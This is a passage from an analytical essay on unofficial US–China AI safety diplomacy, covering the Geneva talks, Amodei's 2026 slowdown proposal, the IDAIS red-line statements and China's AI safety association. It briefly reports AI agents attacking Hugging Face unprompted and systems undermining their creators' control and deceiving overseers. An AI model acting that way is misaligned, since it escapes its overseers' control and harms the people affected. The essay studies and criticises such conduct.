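A professor, on the other hand, can call a product unsafe without risking her employer's revenue. The companies also compete with the Chinese firms they might want to cooperate with. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies began sharing information in April 2026 to catch Chinese competitors using distillation, which means training their own systems on the answers of American models. In a paper published the following month, Anthropic called for tighter controls on chip exports and argued that America was most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it kept its lead in computing power. Fudan University pointed out that the paper appeared during a meeting between Trump and Xi.

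An employee who attends a dialogue may know little about her company's lobbying and disagree with it. Her Chinese counterparts will still have read about it, and can reasonably ask whether a safety proposal also protects her company's market.

### The disclosure

The Financial Times story spread quickly, and the outlets that repeated it described the meetings differently. Trivium China's *Subbing in industry* (2024) called them "private talks" and asked whether companies and experts might achieve what governments could not. Asia Business Daily described them as a rare case of cooperation between rivals. It and Il Sole 24 Ore both used the word "secret", but neither suggested that the companies had done anything wrong.

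*U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024), a Daily Caller News Foundation story, took a more suspicious tone. It described Tsinghua as "CCP-backed" and referred to "so-called misinformation". The facts were largely the same, and the story reported that the White House knew about the talks in advance, which fits badly with "covertly" in the headline. The foundation gives its articles free to other publishers, and local news sites including The Michigan Star ran this one under the same headline.

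The harshest criticism came from an unsigned commentary in Weekly Voice. It called the company representatives naive and irresponsible, warned that China could use such meetings for espionage, and argued that the G7 countries should agree on a common negotiating position before any company talked to China alone. The espionage warning is worth taking seriously, since IAPS has raised a similar worry about technical knowledge leaking out of unofficial talks. The demand for a common position is weaker because it treats the meetings as negotiations. The companies could not negotiate for any government, and nobody has reported that they reached an agreement. Waiting for seven governments to agree would also remove the main reason for having an unofficial channel.

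Salman Shaikh, the group's founder and chief executive, defended the meetings to the Financial Times, saying that his group had seen "an opportunity to bring together key US and Chinese actors working on AI" and that its main aim was to draw attention to the risks and opportunities of models that people use worldwide. His remarks explain why the meetings were worth holding, but not why they were secret, who paid for them or how the group chose the guests, which critics were most likely to ask about.

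Few others commented on the talks. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024) relayed that the White House declined to comment, and Firstpost reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua also declined. Cohen asked the White House, the Shaikh Group, Tsinghua and the two American companies for comment but had received no answer when his story appeared. The only official response came from the Chinese embassy in London, which said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance and develop standards "based on broad consensus" but avoided endorsing these particular meetings.

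None of these reports quotes a legislator. A public letter like the one Senator Rubio wrote about a Chinese scholar in 2018 could have put the companies in a difficult position. Without one, the accusation of secret dealings seems to have had little effect beyond the outlets that made it. But because the companies stayed silent, the public had only an anonymous negotiator's account and a short statement from the organiser to weigh against a charge of naivety.

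### Looking for results

The only influence participants claimed was that the talks had contributed to discussions around the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, and Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. The dates make this possible but leave little time, since the first Geneva meeting took place in the same month as the Security Council's and the second only weeks before the summit. No participant has named a person who took an idea from Geneva to either event, and no official has acknowledged receiving one.

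The companies also had more direct ways to reach governments and did not need a mediator in Switzerland to pass on their views. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary commitments on safety and security to the White House. The companies could have learned something from the talks about what Chinese experts would accept, but there is no public evidence that this changed what they said in New York or Britain.

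One negotiator said further meetings would focus on technical proposals for aligning AI systems with each society's laws, norms and values. This is an awkward subject for an American company because Beijing expects chatbots to follow norms that include political censorship. DailyAI concluded that "we ultimately know little of the outcome of these talks", and no later commitment has a documented link to them.

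A company agreement the following year gives no reason to credit the Shaikh Group with influence. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reported that in September 2024 Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for large language models. None of the three Western companies at the Geneva talks was among these six, and Tencent and Baidu did not attend the talks. The work belonged to a separate body, the World Digital Technology Academy. The agreement does show that Chinese companies will cooperate with American ones on a limited technical task.

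### The companies' appeal in September 2026

Three years after the Geneva talks, company leaders publicly tried to influence both governments with a proposal. No Chinese counterpart helped draft it, so this was not track-two diplomacy, but it still tests whether the people who control AI models can act as diplomats.

The campaign began in July 2026, when more than 1,200 staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. That week, Hajdari (2026) wrote for Euronews that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

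On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan. He gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the developer platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
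2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei could order the first step by himself, needed competitors and lawmakers for the second, and could only ask for the third. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him publicly. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Altman also asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. Jewish World Review reported that Pachocki argued for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies had agreed on shared safety standards. But the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that month that neither company had begun a formal pause.

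Later in September, Altman and Amodei took their case for international coordination to the UN Security Council. Washington had been silent about the companies' talks in Geneva. But the day before the two executives went to the Council, Trump dismissed attempts to coordinate AI development as a globalist plot, according to Yang Chen (2026), writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

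### How China received it

The appeal came at a bad time. AP (2026) reported that on 8 September three American security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and that Beijing hit back the next day. Any worldwide slowdown would need those four companies to take part, and the American firms proposing it were their alleged victims.

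China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of good global governance. Forlini took this as a rejection of the slowdown, but Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) shows that Guo was asked a narrower question, about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security. His reply was hostile, but it left open how Beijing would respond to a slowdown proposed by someone else on other terms.

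The analysts Global Times interviewed focused on the companies' motives. Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers for others. The newspaper added that Amodei's essay appeared a day after the press disclosed Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose its experts accordingly, but some Americans said much the same. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

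Suspicion about motive doesn't show whether the plan is good. A company about to sell shares might gain from rules that burden smaller competitors, but it also takes a risk by telling investors that its products could become catastrophic. The plan's terms are a better guide to China's reaction than the company's motives. Amodei wrote that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also supported continued controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese official reading this would have seen an invitation to slow down while China was behind, with no promise of better chips in return.

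One argument for those terms is that if China would accept limits only from a stronger rival, export controls are leverage, and giving them up early would waste it. But leverage works when the other side knows what it would get by agreeing. Amodei (2026) repeated in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

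A private meeting could easily have exposed this problem, since a Tsinghua scholar would probably have explained how the section on China would sound in Beijing. Samm Sacks told NPR that she had heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" in the unofficial talks she joined that summer. Before the appeal, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy had also observed that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries were beginning to speak more openly about preparing for very advanced AI. Some Chinese experts were evidently willing to discuss the danger, but not necessarily to accept Amodei's remedy.

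The appeal had more success at home. Amodei reported in November that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The order of events is consistent with the appeal having some influence, but the account comes from Amodei, who made the proposal. By then both he and Altman said their companies had slowed some internal development. Altman said OpenAI had lost a real competitive advantage as a result.

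Senior Chinese advisers who met in Hong Kong on 2 December, at a forum Tsinghua co-hosted, rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, as saying, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Yet Gao accepted restrictions on systems that might rewrite their own goals or go beyond their designed limits. In his November essay, Amodei calls for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The two positions overlap enough to give engineers from both countries something specific to discuss, if their employers and governments let them.

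## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Amodei drafted his plan for slowing AI without a Chinese co-author, and senior Chinese advisers rejected it. Since 2023, a group of prominent Chinese and Western scientists has tried to avoid that problem by writing together. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), they meet in private, agree on a short statement about the gravest dangers of AI, and publish it, signed, in Chinese and English. IDAIS needs publicity because its organisers hope officials will notice who signed, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept quiet at first.

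### The founders and their host

Four professors convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, used to be president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. All four were still taking part at the fifth meeting, in April 2026.

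Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, develop the Oxford meeting. They then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum began under FAR.AI's legal and financial umbrella. FAR.AI announced that the forum had become an independent non-profit, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

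Before he co-founded the forum, Heide studied Chinese AI and technology policy at several research groups and consultancies, according to *Fynn Heide*, a profile on FAR.AI's site. He had also co-written the 2023 guide for organisers with Guest and Aird. The guide identified a use for joint statements, and Heide has built IDAIS around them.

The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, an American charity. The foundation's grant listing, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, shows $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. By Ruhl's estimate of what a session costs, that would pay for one to four meetings. Co-hosts of the dialogues have included the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Berggruen Institute, which also helped fund the Brookings dialogue.

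In Beijing and Venice, the scientists finished their statement before presenting it to officials or policy experts. This order protects everyone's independence, since no government has to defend or disown a text it did not help write. But the people who would have to carry out the proposals cannot say which ones are workable until the statement is finished.

The English and Chinese versions of the statements do not always match. The Oxford statement's English text says that AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese text says that it will. The English text of the 2026 London statement ends by warning that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese text gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These look like translation slips, and neither changes a recommendation, but such small differences can cause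 trouble once governments rely on the wording.

### Five statements

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, four of them from institutions in mainland China. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text, which the group published on 31 October, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories wanted compulsory registration for AI models above a certain level of capability, independent audits of the companies that make the most advanced ones, and "red lines". If a system crossed a red line, its developer would have to shut down every copy immediately. The signatories did not yet define these lines. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

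The definitions came in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed that no AI system should:

1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
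4. be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Deception is on the list because it would undermine the tests for everything else. Some of the red lines forbid an ability rather than an action, so a regulator could stop a model that was able to copy itself in a laboratory test before it had done any harm. The rule on power-seeking is much harder to apply, since someone has to decide how much influence is undue. The participants put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs that a system would stay within the lines. Countries whose rules fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets.

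Twenty-four people signed the text, more than half of them from Chinese institutions and companies. It did not commit their employers to anything. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the group in Beijing. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which had stayed away from the Geneva talks, also joined.

In Venice that September, the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. Safety authorities in each country would agree on how to report accidents and respond to emergencies. Before releasing any model whose abilities passed an early-warning threshold set short of a red line, developers would have to produce a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists. Governments and philanthropists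 would fund research into verifying what developers, and eventually other countries, say about their systems, a problem that the test ban's negotiators largely did not have to solve. Possible methods include audits and mechanisms built into AI chips.

About thirty people signed the statement in Venice. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's press release, policy experts "including former heads of state" joined for the later part of the meeting. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was one of them and signed. Other signatories included the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a researcher at Anthropic and a senior official of Singapore's digital regulator.

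The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners. By then researchers had evidence of AI systems deceiving people, and the participants wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring, and urged more research on systems that are safe by design. They also called for red lines and suggested that an international body could help verify compliance. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories. Two worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the Chinese industry ministry.

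The latest meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with criminals, terrorists and other "non-state actors" who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in Chinese and English. The participants expected that people with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on the levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested and, where necessary, its release delayed. These duties would rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they recommended compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and removing the most dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled.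 They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four founders signed.

The demands changed between meetings. In Oxford and Beijing, the signatories asked for a third of research budgets. In Venice they asked for "a significant fraction" of global spending, and in London they specified no share. The London statement also omits the phrase "red lines". The biggest change is whose conduct the scientists want to restrict. The Beijing red lines would apply to any AI system, including one that a government built for its own hackers, whereas the London statement asks governments to act together against private criminals. Governments will find that easier to accept, and it does not restrict their own cyberattacks.

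### Scientific authority without a mandate

IDAIS's standing comes mainly from its participants' expertise. Xu and Sun's complaint about a shortage of scientists could hardly apply to a meeting that Bengio, Hinton and Yao attend. The scientists' authority is strongest on technical questions, such as whether a model could hide an ability during testing. It is weaker on whether a country should give up open-weight models, because that also depends on who would lose business or access to cheap technology.

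The signatories have no mandate from any government, but several of the Chinese ones are close to their own government. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is the former vice minister who led the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for Carnegie, briefly profiles others. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping.

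Western signatories have official connections too. The British government chose Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. But no serving American official appears on the lists from the Oxford to Shanghai meetings, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS's account of the first four meetings mentions no comparable session with American officials, though some of the policymakers in Venice may have been American. IDAIS has much better access to officials in Beijing than in Washington, a problem Cuhadar calls asymmetrical transfer.

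A Singaporean regulator and two researchers from a ministry's institute also took part, which blurs the line between track two and track 1.5. Yet IDAIS asks participants to publicly sign policy recommendations, which most unofficial dialogues avoid. This makes it harder for a government to distance itself from a serving official who signs than from one who only attends.

### Objections and replies

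The signatories are unelected, and Senator Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar applies just as well to scientists who meet in a luxury hotel in Beijing to draft rules for an industry. Some of the organisers also sign, as four members of the Safe AI Forum's staff did with the Venice statement. Nearly all the signatories come from China or rich countries, an imbalance probably familiar to the delegates from poorer countries whose frustration Edelman noticed in Geneva.

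The signatories can answer Kennedy better than the biologists could. The scientists at Asilomar were deciding the conditions for their own experiments, whereas IDAIS asks governments to regulate, and governments can refuse. Its members also don't all agree with each other. In February 2025 Fu Ying publicly disagreed with Bengio about open-source models, arguing in the South China Morning Post that openness helps people find faults, although she accepted that such models may be easier to misuse. Bengio has warned that releasing increasingly powerful open-source models could lead to catastrophe.

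Some politicians think AI safety is a distraction. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Gao Wen's remark in Hong Kong that development is paramount reflects a similar priority in China. Other governments care more about harms that people already suffer. Singer and colleagues point out that when France and India announced their own AI safety bodies in January 2025, neither mentioned the possibility of losing control over advanced systems.

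The London signatories answered the charge of obstructing progress by citing Chernobyl, which damaged the nuclear industry for decades even though modern reactors are far safer. They argued that an AI disaster would destroy public trust and, with it, many of the technology's benefits. This is a good argument to make to people like Vance and Gao if a disaster is reasonably likely. It is of little use to someone who has already lost a job to an algorithm or been the target of a faked video, and who wants to know why famous scientists are discussing pathogens instead.

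Many American policymakers doubt that any technical cooperation with China is wise. According to Singer and colleagues, they fear that cooperation would improve technology with military uses, and some in Congress have proposed restricting joint AI research. The US government has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed foreign organisations. People from the academy signed the first three IDAIS statements, but none signed in Shanghai, though they may just have been busy.

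Chinese scientists may also be limited in what they can say. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are usually party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Fu, Xue and Yao therefore probably sign only statements that the Chinese government can tolerate. The omission of state hackers from the London statement fits that pattern, though American officials would hardly have welcomed a passage on the subject either. In September 2025, a broader group of more than 200 scientists and politicians supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked for an international agreement. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the call's examples of what to prohibit included mass surveillance and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. Neither is among the five red lines from the Beijing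 dialogue.

Cautious participants can still be sincere, however. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao told a Chinese audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He didn't need an official to tell him to say this, and it went well beyond what the leadership was saying at the time. Singer and colleagues judge that experts like him "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophe. Closeness to government can also be useful, as Weisskopf found with the Soviet delegates at Pugwash, and an American at IDAIS could say the same of Xue.

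The last objection is that the statements have no force. In 2024 developers pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks with clear limits on risk, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the pledge. Companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. A scientists' statement is even less binding than these companies' pledges. The London signatories conceded that voluntary promises are not enough when they called for a legal compact. The scientists cannot make officials want to act, but they can still supply a draft for those who already do, as Ruhl's idea of a diplomatic subsidy would predict.

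### Zhang's claim

In the press release from Venice, Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped found the series, said its statements had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in writing policies and regulations. He did not name a policy or an official, and he was speaking in publicity for the dialogue. But he knows the Chinese system well, and senior officials in Beijing had received one of the statements six months earlier and, according to IDAIS, "expressed enthusiasm".

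The part of the claim about "many governments" is weaker. The most obvious example would be the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which nearly thirty governments, including China's, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Oxford statement came out only days earlier, when diplomats must have been close to finishing the declaration. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same summit, so those plans were also well advanced.

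The timing is more favourable in China's case. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, a plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for risk warnings and emergency response. In July 2026 Xi spoke about preventing loss of control, as recorded in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

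Each of these has other explanations. The official commentary on the plenum's decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, none of which is central to IDAIS. In 2021, two years before the scientists met in Oxford, China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue chaired the committee that wrote them. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, but according to the newsletter *Special Edition* he later warned in public that self-improving AI could escape control. Chinese leaders had several sources for the same worry.

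### How China got a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a better place to look for influence. Its leaders launched it in February 2025, during the Paris summit, and described it as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to find out where it came from.

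The study describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a coalition of Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and other existing institutions. At the time, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. Its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Several Chinese groups had wanted to become the national institute, and forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. Fu wrote that the association had government support, but it is unclear which ministry gave it. The name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

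Others have been less impressed. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* described it as a loose network with no secretariat, a possible sign that Beijing had not yet decided what it wanted. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford's DigiChina project, described it as an attempt to join the national institutes, which had formed an international network without China.

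According to Singer and colleagues, some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a Chinese institute mainly in response to the Bletchley summit and the institutes that Britain and the United States announced there. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea. The next month, Yao and Zhang publicly urged China to set one up, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reported. Rumours and rival bids followed until the launch in Paris.

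IDAIS plays a small part in this history. Singer and colleagues mention the Oxford statement as one of several signs that Chinese experts were taking the danger seriously, alongside a one-sentence warning about extinction that scientists and industry leaders had signed that May. They also mention Yao's role as a convener and the statements that Xue signed. They do not credit the dialogues with the decision to create the association, and they think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a voice in international discussions. They had no obvious reason to understate IDAIS's role. Guest had written the 2023 guide with Heide, and Carnegie's president had signed the Venice statement.

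Yet the wording of the association's first public document suggests a closer connection than their account does. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's in Shanghai hosted the launch event, and the document they presented there resembles earlier IDAIS texts in several places.

| IDAIS statements, 2024 | CnAISDA document, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Governments need "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | The world should be "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
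| Safety institutes exist "to advance testing, research and standards-setting" (Venice) | Safety institutes exist "to accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
| Scientists should "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and set "early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | Scientists and governments should agree on "risks and red lines", and there should be "early warning thresholds" for systems that could prove catastrophic |

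The second row is weak evidence because, as Singer and colleagues observe, the British institute had the same stated functions. The similarities in the other two rows are harder to attribute to chance. In the Chinese version of the association's document, the word translated as "proliferation" means "distribution", which makes the first pair even closer. The order of the dates is also consistent with influence, and Xue and Yao, who had signed both IDAIS statements, are likely to have passed the ideas on.

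The phrase "a global public good" seems to have spread in a similar way. The Oxford signatories applied it to AI safety in October 2023. In July 2024, Xue was the lead drafter of a report by several Chinese institutions on the same theme, and that September the Venice participants made it the title of their statement. The term is common in economics, so Xue could have found it elsewhere.

This is the best available evidence for Zhang's claim, and it supports a modest version of it. A government-backed Chinese body's proposal to the world included language that Chinese and Western scientists had worked out together. But Xue and Yao may have just reused sentences they had helped write, and the association has no power to regulate anyone. The dialogues probably gave them vocabulary that foreign experts had already accepted. No official has said that this changed anything their government did.

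### The fate of the red lines

To count as adopting one of the Beijing red lines, a law or company policy would have to forbid a system from having a certain ability or taking a certain action, and there would have to be some sign that the idea came from IDAIS. Mentioning the same danger would not be enough. Many companies already had voluntary policies that tied their precautions to a model's abilities, and the Venice participants wrote that their own approach built on these. A company that limits automated hacking may therefore not have taken the idea from the scientists, who could equally have taken it from the company.

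The most promising place to look for IDAIS's influence is Chinese industry. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments published by an industry alliance that works under the industry ministry's guidance. On 26 July 2025, the day after the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the launch of an expanded version at a session hosted by CnAISDA in the same city. It added commitments on preventing risks from the most advanced AI and on international cooperation, according to Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site. Hinton, Yao and Bengio attended the session. The two CAICT researchers who signed the IDAIS statement that week, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, both chair groups within the alliance.

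The same people attended both meetings within days of each other, so an idea could have passed between them, but the companies must have largely settled their additions before the scientists finished their statement. Singer and colleagues trace the original commitments to the Seoul pledges instead. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

Participants in the dialogues have also joined government-backed work elsewhere. All four founders sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which includes human oversight and the ability to interrupt a system among its principles. The Oxford signatories had asked for both. The institute's director, Lam Kwok-Yan, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, so he is a likely channel for ideas from the dialogues. But most AI safety experts would include both principles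 anyway, so they may not have come from the dialogues.

AI systems have approached the red lines faster than governments have acted to enforce them. In March 2024 the scientists said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. In the London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR reproduced the next month, the signatories warned that some systems could already perform offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, and that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged.

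## Dialogues that seek wider representation

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, Secretary-General António Guterres cautioned that many nations have had little say in decisions that may shape their futures. They have had even less say in the unofficial talks. The Brookings dialogue includes only American and Chinese teams, and nearly all the IDAIS signatories come from China or rich countries. Nobody at these meetings is accountable to, for example, a nurse in Bangladesh who may have to work with AI systems that those countries build.

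Two organisations have tried to bring in more countries and professions. Globethics, which is based in Geneva and works on ethics in education and public policy, began a series called "Track II Diplomacy for AI Global Safety" in 2025. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, runs a regular meeting called the Athens Roundtable.

### The Globethics roundtables

Globethics held three dialogues in 2025. The first was a dinner in July, alongside a UN technology summit in Geneva. One co-host was Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose dean, Xue Lan, had signed IDAIS statements, so the new series was linked to IDAIS from the start. The second took place at Globethics' own forum in Geneva. The third was a panel that Globethics chaired in November at a conference hosted by the University of Melbourne (Globethics, *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in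 Melbourne*, 2025).

The second dialogue has the fullest public record, which is Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026). The dialogue consisted of a session on AI safety, a session on how AI affects human knowledge, and a dinner. The participants came from diplomacy, civil society, universities, industry and AI research. Delegates from twelve diplomatic missions attended the dinner, including those of Bangladesh, China, the European Union, Jordan, Panama and South Africa. Because serving diplomats took part, the dialogue was closer to track 1.5 than its name suggests.

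Globethics does not explain how it chose these people, whom it calls its "community of practice". Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable* describes the guests at the first dinner as "experts and eminent leaders". Inviting people from many countries does not make them representatives of those countries. An expert from an Indian foundation can explain how a chatbot fails in a village school, which an engineer in California may never have considered, but nobody in India sent her to speak for them. Participants complained that rules written by "the elite part of society" rarely solve the problems that matter, and an invitation-only dinner is open to the same criticism.

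### Harms that people already suffer

Experts at the July dinner had sorted the risks by whether the danger comes from an advanced system itself or from the people using it, and by whether it lies in the future or has already arrived. At the second dialogue, one expert suggested also grouping risks by whether they concern society, rights, content or security. The participants there would not rank the risks, and one of them thought it "almost impossible" to put any above the others.

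Much of the discussion concerned harms that the IDAIS statements hardly touch. Some language models treat Arabic dialects as mistakes and "correct" them into the standard language. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that tended to mark families with dual nationality as high-risk, and some of their children ended up in foster care. A former minister had seen a colleague ask for licences to upload all the country's financial data to a chatbot to avoid reading full reports. Uploading the data would be a security risk as well as bad government, and the request would probably never have come up at a meeting of famous computer scientists.

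A former parliamentarian also pointed out that keeping a human in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons is not enough, because that person may rely too heavily on an AI system's advice. The statement that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima does not address this risk.

The participants were much less receptive to warnings about superintelligence. When someone raised Geoffrey Hinton's fears, most of the other experts objected. Some argued that such talk distracts governments from surveillance and human rights abuses, and lets companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already causing. This is a reasonable worry, because officials have limited time. Others said that superintelligence was still far off, and one dismissed current AI as "just probability". That judgement has aged badly. In July 2026, Globethics' *A sense of urgency and the fear of the unfolding dawn* quoted Demis Hassabis,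 the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that humanity is "standing at the foothills of the singularity", and treated his warning as a reason to act.

The report makes twelve recommendations. Companies should have to identify a system's existential risks before selling it, and specify how people will oversee it. Poorer countries should get help building the skills and infrastructure they need to negotiate over AI. Schools that introduce coding should give equal weight to critical thinking. The report also calls for a shared system for reporting harms and spotting new ones, "some kind of radar system". Participants also suggested using AI to reveal bias in past decisions by hospitals and social services, instead of letting it make new decisions.

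Most of these proposals have no deadline or named institution to carry them out, though one complaint at the roundtables was that AI governance already had too many principles and too few measures. The proposal on existential risk is also confusing, because its examples are the decay of knowledge and the erosion of minority languages and cultures. These are serious losses, but a company could follow the proposal by writing about dialects without assessing whether its system might escape control.

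### What a transcript adds

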